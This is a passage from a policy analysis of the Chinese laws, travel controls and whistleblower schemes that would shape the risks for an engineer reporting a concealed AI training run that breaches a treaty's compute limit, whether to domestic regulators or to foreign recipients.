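Two cases that officials publicised in 2025 also involved technology workers. The MSS described an overseas marketing director surnamed Wang, who moved between leading technology firms and earned more than 2 million yuan from over 600 consultations with foreign clients between 2020 and 2022. Global Times' *Chinese tech firm employee punished for leaking confidential information* (2025) says the authorities prosecuted Wang and several accomplices, but gives no sentence. In July 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced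 14 people for infringing trade secrets in chip technology from Huawei's HiSilicon unit, according to China Fund News' *The involved valuation exceeds 300 million yuan!* (2025). Zunpai, the company that used the secrets, was a Chinese start-up, so the case concerned domestic competition.

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe the prosecution of an AI company's employee for disclosing information abroad. There may have been no such prosecutions, but officials rarely name the employer in these cases, and one described only as a "leading technology firm" could be an AI developer.

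### Lawyers and closed trials

China's Criminal Procedure Law requires courts to close trials that involve state secrets. Other countries also close hearings to protect classified evidence, but China lets investigators control a suspect's access to a lawyer as well. In cases of endangering national security, which include offences under Articles 110 and 111 of the Criminal Law, a defence lawyer needs their permission to meet the suspect during the investigation. An engineer suspected under either article could be questioned for months before getting legal advice.

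The authorities revoked the licence of Shi's first lawyer, Guo Guoting, on 24 February 2005, about two weeks before the trial, and later placed Guo under house arrest, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Appeals Court Upholds 10-Year Sentence for Journalist Shi Tao* (2005). Guo therefore could not appear at the trial. Xue waited more than a year to see a lawyer, and showed American consular officials burns that, Xue said, interrogators had made with cigarettes. Chinese officials exceeded several legal time limits, and about two and a half years passed between Xue's detention and sentence.

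More recent practice is not clearly better. Journalist Dong Yuyu spent the first six months of detention without contact with the outside world, according to PEN International. Lawyers could later visit once a month, but the family could not visit for over three years. Radio Free Asia's *China jails journalist Dong Yuyu for 7 years for ‘spying’* (2024) reports that the closed trial ended in July 2023 and the verdict came 16 months later. The court read the verdict aloud but did not give Dong's lawyers or family a copy, according to ABC News' *China sentences journalist detained at meal with Japanese diplomat to 7 years*.

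A commercial-secrets charge should give the engineer better protection. Article 219-1 is in the chapter on economic crimes, so a lawyer should not need investigators' permission to visit, and the special power to hold national security suspects in residential surveillance at a designated location should not apply. The court can still close the trial to protect commercial secrets if a party asks.

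Investigators choose the initial charge, though, and can reduce it later. In July 2009 they accused four employees of the mining company Rio Tinto of stealing state secrets, but a month later they changed the accusations to bribery and infringing commercial secrets, according to the Commission's account of Xue's case. An engineer's charge might also be reduced after weeks of detention under the stricter rules.

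### How far the known cases apply

These prosecutions are not a representative sample. The MSS publicises cases to warn people against spying, and it has little reason to announce an investigation that found nothing. Press-freedom groups campaign for journalists, and foreign governments raise the cases of their own citizens. Other defendants may remain unknown. Rights groups learned of Fan's life sentence only in 2007, six years after the trial, when a former fellow prisoner described it.

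Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people sent documents abroad without being caught, or how many received only a warning. The engineer therefore cannot use the cases to estimate the probability of prosecution or the average sentence. None of the cases concerned an AI treaty, and a government that had just promised to protect informants might hesitate to prosecute one.

The cases are better evidence about which defences fail. Courts convicted Shi, who disputed that the material was secret; Xue, who said his material was on open sale; and Dong, who was not paid. Three or four cases are enough to show that a lawyer could not safely promise the engineer an acquittal on any of these grounds.

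### The likely charge in each version

If a company concealed a breach, an engineer who took the logs to a Chinese regulator should not face any of the charges for supplying foreigners, and Article 398 would apply only if the logs contained a state secret. If the engineer sent them to a foreign newspaper or treaty body instead, Article 219-1 would fit best, and it carries up to five years in prison in an ordinary case. Prosecutors could also treat the logs as intelligence under Article 111. The usual maximum would again be five years unless the harm was serious, but the engineer would have weaker rights to a lawyer.

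If the state had approved the breach, the same email could bring a much longer sentence. Under the 2001 interpretation, the sentence would range from 10 years to life if a ministry had classified the run as top secret. If officials had approved the run without classifying it, they could still classify it after the story appeared, as they did with the oil database. Prosecutors could also treat the diplomatic damage to China as serious harm, so more convincing evidence might lead to a longer sentence.

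## Travel controls on AI and chip personnel, 2025 to 2026

An engineer who fears that officers will trace an email might prefer to meet a foreign journalist or inspector in person, outside China. Since early 2025 the authorities have reportedly made it harder for leading AI staff at private companies to travel abroad. A regulation in force since September 2026 also gives officials new grounds for stopping citizens at the border.

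Unlike an exit ban, a travel approval requirement lets a person leave the country after getting permission for each trip. Officials can impose it on people who are not suspected of anything. Some employers have also reportedly collected their staff's passports. The regulation on exit bans is public, but nearly everything known about the travel approvals and passport collection comes from anonymous sources.

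### From advice to approval

In the first reported step, Chinese authorities advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal on 28 February 2025. According to Reuters' summary of that report, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials discouraged executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, from visiting the United States or its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. GZERO Media (2025) adds that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and that there was no official ban.

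The Journal relied on people familiar with the matter, and China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to Reuters. The report said that the founder of a major AI start-up had cancelled an American trip in 2024 after instructions from Beijing, and that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Only the first case is good evidence of official control, since Liang may have had other reasons to decline.

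In March 2025, The Information reported tighter limits at DeepSeek. Three people familiar with the company said its executives had forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says that employees working on AI models had to surrender their passports, but that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. NDTV, citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, held the passports. It was also unclear how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees were affected.

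The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, says the travel controls at DeepSeek began "earlier this year". But it also says they began shortly after the success of R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025, so "this year" is almost certainly a mistake.

A private company's right to keep its employees' passports is doubtful. China's Passport Law forbids organisations and individuals from illegally withholding passports, so an employer should need the employee's agreement or some legal authority. Few engineers would want to sue their employer over a withheld passport.

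On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun restricting travel by staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those doing advanced AI work whom officials considered strategically important needed approval from the "relevant authorities" before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). This went further than the 2025 advice, which left the final decision to the traveller.

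It is unclear who must ask for permission to travel. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a republished version of the report, says the requirement applies to "some" AI professionals. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, lists founders, researchers and executives, but notes that the criteria are unknown. Officials judge people by their strategic importance, not by seniority or employer alone, according to Ground News' *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the industry ministry declined to comment. An engineer with access to the logs of a very large training run might well need permission, but has no published list to check.

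The Next Web also says that top researchers at several firms were being asked to hand their passports to their employers, and suggests that the controls could reach several thousand people. It gives no source for that number. Nusca mentions passport holds only as an older practice for academics, public employees and executives of state companies. The approval requirement is therefore better supported than the claim that AI companies in general are collecting passports.

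Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that the controls had been extended further, to some spouses and children of leading figures in AI and semiconductors, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). These relatives now needed official approval even for short trips. The measures were not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether they covered the relatives of everyone under restriction. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), two of Bloomberg's sources said government departments had already told several specialists about the rule for families. Officials also planned to add more people to the list over time.

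Bloomberg's two reports are consistent with each other and with the earlier ones. But other outlets mostly repeated them, so those articles add little confirmation. The government does not appear to have published any rule requiring staff at private AI companies to ask permission to travel.

### The Manus case

Manus is an AI start-up founded in China that moved its headquarters to Singapore. The American company Meta bought it for $2 billion. In March 2026, Chinese authorities barred its chief executive from leaving China, according to press reports cited by CISTEC. Ground News, crediting the Financial Times, reports that the authorities stopped two co-founders from leaving while investigating the acquisition. The chief executive may have been one of the two.

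In April the government demanded that Meta unwind the purchase, Nusca reports. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) says the deal "apparently" aroused concern about the transfer of advanced technology. Neither ABC News nor Nusca quotes a government statement of reasons, but that explanation is plausible, especially given what officials did later that month. According to The Next Web, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments told AI companies, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, to refuse American capital unless they had clearance.

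The founders were trying to sell a company, so their case is weak evidence of how officials would treat a whistleblower. It does show that moving a company's headquarters abroad doesn't protect its staff while they are in China, and that months before the new regulation took effect, officials could already stop AI personnel from leaving.

### Older powers to stop a citizen leaving

The *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), reproduced by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, is the main statute and took effect in July 2013. Article 3 protects citizens' lawful right to leave and enter the country. Article 12 lists the people who may not leave, including criminal suspects and anyone whose departure a State Council department thinks may endanger national security or interests.

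Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law contains two further powers to stop people from leaving China. The Ministry of State Security can bar a citizen from leaving for "a certain period" if it thinks the person may endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests once abroad. State security organs at provincial level or above can also have suspected spies stopped at the border. The ministry can use the first power without suspecting the person of having done anything wrong.

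| Power | Who decides | What officials must find | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 law, Article 12(5) | A State Council department | Departure may endanger national security or interests | None stated |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 33, future harm | The Ministry of State Security | The person may do serious harm after leaving | "A certain period" |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 33, suspected spies | A provincial or higher state security organ | Suspicion of espionage | None stated |
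| 2026 regulation, conduct abroad | A State Council department or a provincial government | Unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | Six months to three years after return |
| 2026 regulation, technology | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | A breach of technology trade or similar rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | None stated |

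If the Ministry of State Security learned that the engineer planned to show the logs to a foreign journalist in Singapore, it could use Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law to prevent the trip without proving that the logs were a state secret. The law requires the state security organs to cancel a ban promptly once the reason for it has gone, but those organs decide when that is. They could say that the risk remained because the engineer still knew about the breach.

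A 2019 internal notice from the Shandong High People's Court to the province's courts set a usual maximum for border alerts of three months at a time, or one year at a time for suspects in major national security crimes. Officials who wanted to stop a criminal suspect also had to supply a document such as the decision to open the case. The time limits make officials reconsider a ban periodically, but they apply "each time", which implies that officials can renew the alert. The rules may have changed since 2019.

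Even before the 2026 regulation, critics thought that officials used exit bans too freely. Safeguard Defenders (2023), a human rights group, argued that the bans were growing in scope and scale. Limits on private travel have long applied to senior officials and to state executives with access to confidential information, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Reuters found in 2023 that civil servants and employees of state-linked companies were facing tighter limits. The limits reported at Alibaba and DeepSeek are new in that they reach privately employed staff.

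### The 2026 exit and entry regulation

The State Council adopted its exit and entry regulation on 22 July 2026, according to Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*. It published the text on 31 July, and the regulation took effect on 15 September. Most of the 19 articles cover matters unrelated to AI, such as safety warnings for tourists, false visa applications and agencies that help people emigrate.

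The 2012 law allows other laws and regulations to add grounds for refusing exit. Officials relied on that provision when explaining the new grounds in a question-and-answer text carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026). The regulation does not create a crime and does not need to, because an exit ban is an administrative measure.

#### Breaking technology trade rules

Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) provides the text in Chinese and English. Under the third paragraph of Article 4, the commerce ministry or another relevant department may bar a citizen from leaving China for violating "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

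The paragraph on technology violations does not require a conviction, or even a fine. The article's first paragraph, on people who obtain travel documents by fraud or cross the border illegally, applies only after officials have punished them with administrative detention. The technology paragraph has no such condition, so a ministry can apparently decide for itself that a person broke the rules. The word "may" lowers the standard further, since the ministry needs only a risk of harm. The paragraph also sets no term for the ban, whereas bans under the first two paragraphs last six months to three years.

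Commentators disagree about whether a ban requires a violation. BNN Bloomberg reports that the rules bar citizens "deemed a potential threat" to technology security. CISTEC similarly thinks they provide a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific rule such as an export control. Song and Guan's *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, concludes that a ban requires a violation and that officials cannot impose one solely because of someone's job or employer. The Chinese text supports Song and Guan, because it mentions the violation first. Their reading offers the engineer limited protection, though, because the 2012 law and Article 33 already allow bans on people who have broken no rule.

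An engineer who had only read the logs at work would not have violated any technology trade rule. Sending them abroad might be a violation, because China's Export Control Law covers giving controlled items, including technical data, to foreigners. It would be hard to classify the number of chips and the running time as controlled technology, since they describe the size of a run. Logs that showed how the company kept 50,000 chips working together might fit that category better.

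The engineer might also break the rules before meeting anyone. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even conversations could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. They say AI and integrated circuits need particular attention. A laptop with the full logs would therefore be riskier to carry than a page showing the chip count.

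#### Conduct abroad

The second paragraph of Article 4 applies to citizens who engage in unlawful or criminal activities abroad that endanger national security and interests. A State Council department can bar them from leaving again for six months to three years, counted from the day they return to China. The government of the province where they live can do the same after a Chinese embassy or another body verifies the conduct.

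If the engineer gave the logs to a treaty body while on holiday in Switzerland and then flew home, officials could treat the handover as espionage under the Counter-Espionage Law, and therefore as unlawful activity abroad. The regulation does not specify which country's law the activity must violate, so the meeting's legality under Swiss law would probably not protect the engineer. Unlike the technology paragraph, this one requires conduct that endangers national security and interests, and the possibility that it could do so is not enough. In practice, the officials who decide whether to impose the ban also judge whether the conduct met this requirement.

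The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) points out that embassies and provincial governments judge what a person did abroad. No court has to find that the person broke the law. Embassies only verify, but that still gives diplomats a reason to collect information about Chinese visitors. An embassy might learn of an engineer's meeting from another Chinese guest at the same conference.

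A ban that runs from the date of return would not affect an engineer who stayed in Switzerland, but the engineer could still be prosecuted in China for the disclosure itself.

#### Who the rules are aimed at

ABC News reports that a week before the regulation took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China tried to reassure the public that it targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. This is a fair description of much of the regulation, which is partly meant to stop criminals from luring people abroad to work in scam centres, and most Chinese travellers will probably never notice it.

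The statement is less reassuring for the engineer, because whether a disclosure is illegal is the point in dispute. The agency also doesn't decide who may leave the country. The commerce ministry and the state security organs can decide that, and the agency's online posts don't bind them.

Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of the Taiwanese government body that handles policy towards China, said that the rules "legalize" border controls that previously had no legal basis and give officials more discretion. Taiwan's government is not a neutral judge of Beijing, and Shen overstates the first point, since the 2012 law already allowed bans on national security grounds. The second point is fair, because the commerce ministry can now act on its own finding of a trade violation without claiming a wider threat to national security.

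The regulation doesn't explain the travel approvals that Bloomberg reported. Song and Guan say that it doesn't introduce a completely new approval system. Article 4 doesn't require a law-abiding engineer to ask permission before booking a flight, or authorise restrictions on a spouse or child who has done nothing wrong. The approvals may rest on the rules for people who handle state secrets, on Article 12(5) of the 2012 law, or only on officials' informal influence over companies.

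Song and Guan explain that a public official who travels without the employer's approval normally faces internal discipline, while border officers can enforce an exit ban only if a competent authority has imposed one and notified them. The same should hold for a private employee. An engineer who still had a passport and was under no ban could therefore leave the country without the employer's permission and might lose only the job, but would have no safe way to find out beforehand whether there was a ban.

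### Notice and appeal

Under Article 6 of the regulation, the authority that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing about the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it, unless doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation "or similar matters". Song and Guan describe this as notice before the restriction takes effect, but the Chinese text requires the authority to notify the border officers promptly and to inform the person, without specifying which comes first.

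The exception would probably cover most bans connected with an insider report. Officials who suspected the engineer of passing logs to foreigners could easily argue for keeping the ban secret, because a warning might prompt the engineer to delete messages. The engineer would then discover the ban at the airport. Border officers must explain it using what the deciding authority has told them, so they may have little to say.

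The regulation mentions remedies but creates none, so the general rules on administrative cases apply. As with penalties for espionage, a person normally has 60 days to ask for a review. If a ministry made the decision, the same ministry reviews it. The person can then sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling. A court would probably be no more willing to overrule officials on national security than in an espionage case, particularly if the judge had seen reasons that the engineer had not.

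Exit bans under Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law are even harder to challenge. The law allows people to challenge penalties, compulsory measures and licensing decisions, but it doesn't specify whether an exit ban is any of these. There is even less to challenge when an official doesn't answer a request for travel approval. If the authorities have given no written decision and cited no published rule, a court may well refuse to accept the case.

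### Why officials want the controls

The reports attribute several motives to the government. According to Timsina, officials feared in 2025 that AI experts abroad would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that a foreign government might detain executives and use them as a bargaining chip. Canada had already detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request during Donald Trump's first presidency. The Decoder also reports a concern that American companies could acquire valuable technology.

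By 2026 the reports focused more on keeping people and companies in China. According to InternetUA, the sale of Manus had made officials more worried about losing technology and talent, and the government regarded leading AI engineers as strategic assets. The consultancy Trivium, quoted by ABC News, saw the new regulation as another sign that China was serious about preventing the transfer of important technical knowledge.

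None of these accounts reports that officials introduced the controls to stop whistleblowers. The closest motive they mention is a fear of leaks, which in context seems to concern technical and commercial information that would help American competitors. The controls can still obstruct insider reporting.

Like China, the United States supervises travel by people with sensitive knowledge. Americans with access to classified information generally have to report private foreign trips and get approval in advance. They know about the rule because they applied for a security clearance. But a Chinese engineer in a commercial laboratory has not applied for one, and might learn of the requirement only when a manager or official mentions it.

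### How the controls could affect a report

Travel matters less to insider reporting than it once did, because an engineer can send files abroad without leaving home. A meeting is most useful for establishing trust, since a journalist or inspector could question the engineer at length and judge whether the files were genuine. Both sides could also speak more freely in a country where Chinese officers cannot search the room. Even if a treaty provided for interviews on neutral ground, China could block them by refusing permission for the trip.

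The people with the best evidence about a company's largest training run are also the most likely to need permission to travel, because their knowledge makes them more likely to count as strategically important. The controls may leave junior staff and data-centre contractors free to travel. Some of them could know the number of chips, but they might not know the other figures needed to work out the size of the run.

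Applying for approval would also create a record. China's border officers already know when a citizen leaves and returns. An approval system can add the purpose of the trip, and the briefings described in 2025 would add the names of the people the traveller met. Suppose 40 employees had opened the logs, and a foreign newspaper published the chip count. If only three of them had been abroad in the previous two months, investigators would probably start with those three. The engineer would also have had to name the journalist at the briefing after the trip or lie about the meeting.

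The regulation makes it riskier to give a false reason for a trip. Article 3 requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons when they apply to leave, and allows immigration officers to ask for documents and electronic data to verify them. This is not a general power to search phones, but messages arranging a meeting would be directly relevant to whether an engineer was really going on holiday. If officers find that a traveller made a false statement, they can refuse travel documents or stop the person from leaving.

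An engineer whose employer held their passport might report it lost and apply for another. That would also be a false statement, and officials could treat it as obtaining a travel document by fraud. If they punished it with administrative detention, the first paragraph of Article 4 would allow an exit ban of six months to three years after the detention ended, even if the engineer had told no one about the training run.

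The foreign recipient could have a similar problem when visiting China. Under Article 5, immigration authorities can bar foreigners for one to five years if they lie in a visa application. An inspector or journalist who entered as a tourist to interview the engineer would run that risk.

Limits on relatives' travel may deter reporting more than any of these rules. Without such limits, an engineer could take the family abroad, report the breach from there and not return. If the spouse and children also need approval, officials can keep the family apart by refusing one application, and the engineer might stay silent to avoid that. So far, the reports about families concern founders and senior managers, and an ordinary engineer's relatives may still be free to go.

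Who controls travel matters most in a company-concealed breach. If the company holds the passports, the managers who hid the run from Beijing can also decide whether a witness leaves the country. They could refuse an engineer's request by citing national security, and the engineer would struggle to tell whether any official was involved. The government would then have unintentionally helped the company deceive it. In a state-approved breach, the officials reviewing the application would work for the government that allowed the run, and they might refuse even a genuine holiday.

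The controls could also push some people to leave China for good. InternetUA reports Bloomberg's view that the controls might force ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers between staying in China and moving abroad. Damien Ma, director of the think tank Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, Nusca reports. Departures might put more Chinese AI specialists beyond the reach of an exit ban, but those who left early would know little about the training runs that a treaty body would most need to hear about.

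## Official channels for reporting wrongdoing inside China

An engineer who takes company logs to a Chinese government office avoids the offences that require a foreign recipient, and may be doing what the government wants. Chinese regulators publish hotlines for reports about companies and pay some of the people who use them. However, most of the rules on reporting were written for a single industry. The strongest protections for employees cover areas such as workplace safety and food, and none of the main schemes deals specifically with AI.

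### The general rules

| Rule | Who may report | About what | To whom | Confidentiality | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 41 | Any citizen | Lawbreaking or neglect of duty by state organs and officials | The relevant state organ | Not mentioned | Forbidden; compensation if officials infringe a citizen's rights |
| Criminal Law, Article 254 | Creates no channel, but protects complainants, petitioners, critics and informants | – | – | Not mentioned | Prison for officials who retaliate |
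| State Council opinions, 2019 | Insiders and other informants | Serious violations and major risks | Channels that departments must set up | "Strict protection", without details | No remedy specified |
| Market regulator's reward measures, 2021 | Any individual | Major violations that market regulators handle | Market regulators at any level | Strict; anonymous reports allowed | No remedy against an employer |
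| Work Safety Law and local reward schemes | Anyone, including employees | Hazards and safety violations | Safety regulators | Local rules protect the informant's identity | Employers may not cut pay or dismiss |

The constitutional right is hard to rely on alone, because Chinese courts do not normally decide cases on the constitution. An engineer would need a statute that gives effect to the right.

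Article 254 is such a statute, but it applies only to officials who abuse their position to retaliate against or frame an informant. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or seven in serious cases. The article could apply if a city official had the engineer detained for reporting that official, but not if the company's chief executive fired the engineer. Article 255 does cover company leaders, but it protects only accountants and statisticians who resist breaches of the accounting and statistics laws, so an accountant who refused to hide the purchase of 30,000 chips might have better protection than the engineer who counted the chips.

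The State Council's 2019 opinions on supervising businesses go further in principle, calling for systems for "whistleblowers" and internal informants, with generous rewards for those who report serious violations. According to Clifford Chance's *Whistleblowing in China* (2022), central ministries and provincial governments had to set up systems to protect whistleblowers. But the opinions are instructions to officials, and an employee cannot sue a company for ignoring them.

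### Rewards for reporting a company

The market regulator, which polices matters such as product safety and unfair competition, put some of this into practice with its 2021 reward measures. A reported violation counts as major if it leads to a criminal case, a large fine, a closure or the loss of a licence. It must also involve product safety, a regional or systemic risk, serious danger to people or property, or a suspected crime. A forbidden training run might count as a systemic risk, but only if it broke a rule that market regulators enforce.

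The informant must identify the company, supply key evidence and tell the regulator something it did not already know. The regulator pays only after it has punished the company or sent the case to criminal investigators. Zhong Lun's *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors* says many people consider this threshold relatively high.

The basic reward is 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the fines and confiscated money, depending on the quality of the evidence and the seriousness of the violation. If the company paid a fine of 10 million yuan and the engineer's logs qualified for the top rate, the reward would be 500,000 yuan. Regulators can pay insiders a higher percentage if the local finance department agrees, but the total cannot exceed 1 million yuan. Under Shanghai's 2025 rules, a company fine of 100,000 yuan is large enough to qualify, but the engineer would receive only 5,000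 yuan at the top rate.

An informant can claim a reward anonymously by agreeing on an identity code and password with the regulator. Officials who reveal an informant's identity or warn the company face discipline or prosecution.

Whistleblowers cannot claim a reward if someone else has paid them for the report. DLA Piper's *China's whistleblowing regulations in the spotlight* (2022) translates this exclusion as covering payments from "other entities", which could include a treaty body. The Chinese term, *shichang zhuti*, means market participants, so payment from a competitor would disqualify a whistleblower, but payment from a treaty body probably would not.

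Other regulators run their own reward schemes. In January 2026 China raised the maximum reward for reporting securities violations to 1 million yuan, about $143,000, according to Caixin Global's *China Raises Whistleblower Rewards for Securities Violations to 1 Million Yuan* (2026). By comparison, the American securities regulator paid one informant $50 million in 2020. A 2025 Chinese scheme for drugs and medical devices pays only insiders, including people who left the company within the past year, and they must give their real names.

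The food-safety reporting scheme is probably the best model for one covering AI. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of Global Times, describes an online system through which current staff, recent former staff and business partners can report anonymously to the company or the regulator and track their case. The Food Safety Law also forbids companies to dismiss employees, change their contracts or otherwise retaliate against them for reporting the company.

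### Protection against dismissal

The Work Safety Law similarly bans employers from reducing an employee's pay or benefits, or ending their contract, because they reported a safety problem or refused a dangerous order. Article 73 requires safety regulators to publish ways of contacting them and to check the reports they accept.

Local governments also offer rewards and set confidentiality rules. Under Suzhou's rules, in force since April 2025, the maximum reward can rise to 500,000 yuan if a report prevents exceptionally serious losses. Officials must not reveal who made a report without that person's consent, or show the report to anyone during a site visit.

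These rules would protect an engineer who reported dangerous wiring in a data centre, but probably not one who reported too many chips, since a limit on computing power is not a workplace-safety rule. Beijing's 2026 revision extended its reward scheme from one department to eight, covering fields such as chemicals, fireworks and urban rail, but the scheme's list of main industries does not include AI.

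Copying the work-safety schemes for AI could also exclude some of the best witnesses. Proposed changes in Hongsibu, a district in north-western China, would deny rewards to safety managers who insist on reporting a hazard that they were employed to deal with inside the company. A similar rule for AI could deny rewards to a company's safety team. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide aimed mainly at American legislators, recommends protecting people whose disclosures are part of their normal work.

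Outside the special schemes, an engineer who lost their job would have to rely on ordinary labour law. In labour arbitration, the employer must prove its grounds for dismissal, and would probably cite the confidentiality clause or the copying of the logs. If the dismissal was unlawful, the engineer could seek reinstatement or compensation of two months' pay for each year of service. For high earners, the law caps the monthly pay used in this calculation at three times the local average wage.

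Ganz and Koch recommend much stronger protection. They would treat any dismissal within 90 days of a report as retaliation by default, and would bar employers from using confidentiality agreements to prevent protected disclosures. American law does not generally meet this standard either, although California now protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks.

### Channels for reporting AI companies

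The Cybersecurity Law allows anyone to report conduct that endangers network security to the cyberspace authorities, telecoms authorities or police. The office that receives the report must keep the informant's details confidential and protect their lawful rights. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI that promotes research and computing infrastructure and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not create a reporting channel for AI employees or forbid employers to retaliate against them.

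Separate rules on reporting network incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies and individuals can report through a national hotline (12387), a website, email and three other channels (Huanqiu, 2025). A network incident is an event that harms networks, systems or data. During a hidden training run, the network would be working as its owners intended, so the hotline might not accept the engineer's report. The hotline would be more useful if someone stole the model or if the model broke into another company's computers. The rules mainly set deadlines and duties for companies, and appear not to protect an employee who reports an incident that the company concealed.

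The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to run a complaints system and let users report unlawful services to the authorities. Both channels cover services offered to the public in China. A company that trained a model only for its own use would fall outside the measures, however large the training run.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists two binding national instruments on reporting AI incidents in China, the generative AI measures and the rules on synthetic media, which both took effect in 2023. Both require companies to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. A non-binding government framework also encourages developers and technical institutions to share information about AI vulnerabilities. None of these requires or encourages employees to report their own company for using too much computing power. The legislature does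 not appear to have passed a general AI law in 2026 that would fill this gap.

### Chinese AI companies' own policies

The index found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, the three Chinese companies it covers. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as anonymous reporting and independent investigation. DeepSeek and Z.ai averaged 0 and Alibaba averaged 0.5. These scores match those in the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Anthropic had the highest average, 5.7. The French company Mistral and the American company xAI also scored low, at 0.5 and 1.0.

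The institute gives a score of zero when it finds no information, so a zero does not prove that a company has no policy. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its survey, and Z.ai skipped the questions on whistleblowing. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and promises not to retaliate. It earned no points for protecting an informant's identity or for covering AI safety.

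Some chip engineers may have better internal channels. According to Zhong Lun, rules from 2009 require companies listed on mainland Chinese stock exchanges to have a whistleblowing hotline and protect people who use it. This requirement applies to the chip designer Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai. The rules only encourage other large and medium-sized companies to do the same, so they do not bind DeepSeek, which is not listed anywhere.

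A promise not to retaliate may also offer little protection. In August 2021 an Alibaba employee surnamed Zhou publicly accused a manager and a client of sexual assault, after Alibaba had ignored internal complaints. The company fired the manager after the post spread widely. In November it fired Zhou too, for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation, and it dismissed 10 other employees who had publicised the case internally. China's new Civil Code already required employers to investigate complaints of sexual harassment. The case suggests that an engineer should not rely on the code of ethics alone, although it is five years old and did not involve AI safety.

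### How well confidentiality works in practice

The best-known figure on retaliation comes from June 2010 reports in Legal Daily, a state newspaper, cited in *China's White Paper on Corruption and Official Anti-Corruption* by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. More than 70 per cent of the work-related corruption cases that prosecutors had opened in the previous few years began with a tip, and 70 per cent of those informants reportedly suffered some form of retribution.

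The figure is a poor estimate of the engineer's risk in 2026. It covers people who reported officials, and officials may be better able to retaliate than a company is. It also predates the 2016 rules on protecting people who report officials' crimes, and the 2018 reform that moved most corruption investigations from prosecutors to new supervisory commissions. But it does show that retaliation was widespread even though Article 41 and Article 254 were in force at the time.

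No comparable figure for employees who report companies seems to be public. Officials more often publish the number of reports. Companies' internal systems received more than 12 million reports of safety hazards in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025年我国重特大事故为个位数 今年将深化重点行业领域全链条专项整治* (2026). This suggests that many Chinese employees are willing to report a problem when their managers ask them to, but it is weak evidence about people who report something their managers are hiding.

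Officials could also expose the engineer by accident, even if they kept the engineer's name secret. If only 40 employees had opened the logs and an inspector asked about the 50,000 chips, the company would realize that one of those employees had probably talked. An inspector who could not check the calculation alone might have to ask the company's staff for help. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies receiving reports about AI have their own technical expertise, which would reduce this risk.

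### If the company hid the run from Beijing

If a company concealed a breach of the treaty limit, an engineer's report to a Chinese regulator could be lawful and might earn a reward, provided that the limit had become part of Chinese law. Under the State Council's 2019 opinions, regulators may not act without legal authority. If China had signed the treaty but passed no law or regulation applying it to companies, the regulator might have no violation to investigate and no fine from which to pay the engineer.

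The 2021 reward measures apply only to violations that market regulators handle. If the legislature made the Cyberspace Administration of China the regulator instead, that agency would need its own reward and confidentiality rules.

Until such a law existed, the engineer could look for another offence in the same facts. If the company had smuggled the undeclared chips into China, for example, the engineer could report that to customs. Investigators might seize the chips and stop the run without considering the treaty.

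With a suitable law, the engineer would be in a fairly strong position. The exception for exposing illegal acts to a state organ should protect the engineer against a trade-secrets claim. The main remaining danger would be retaliation by the employer, because the 2021 measures give a dismissed informant no remedy. A treaty law could include the Food Safety Law's ban on retaliation.

### If a local government protects the company

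The company might also have hidden the run from Beijing with help from city officials. A city that had subsidised the data centre and depended on its taxes would have a reason to keep quiet. There seems to be no public case of a city shielding an AI company this way, but the reporting system would make it possible.

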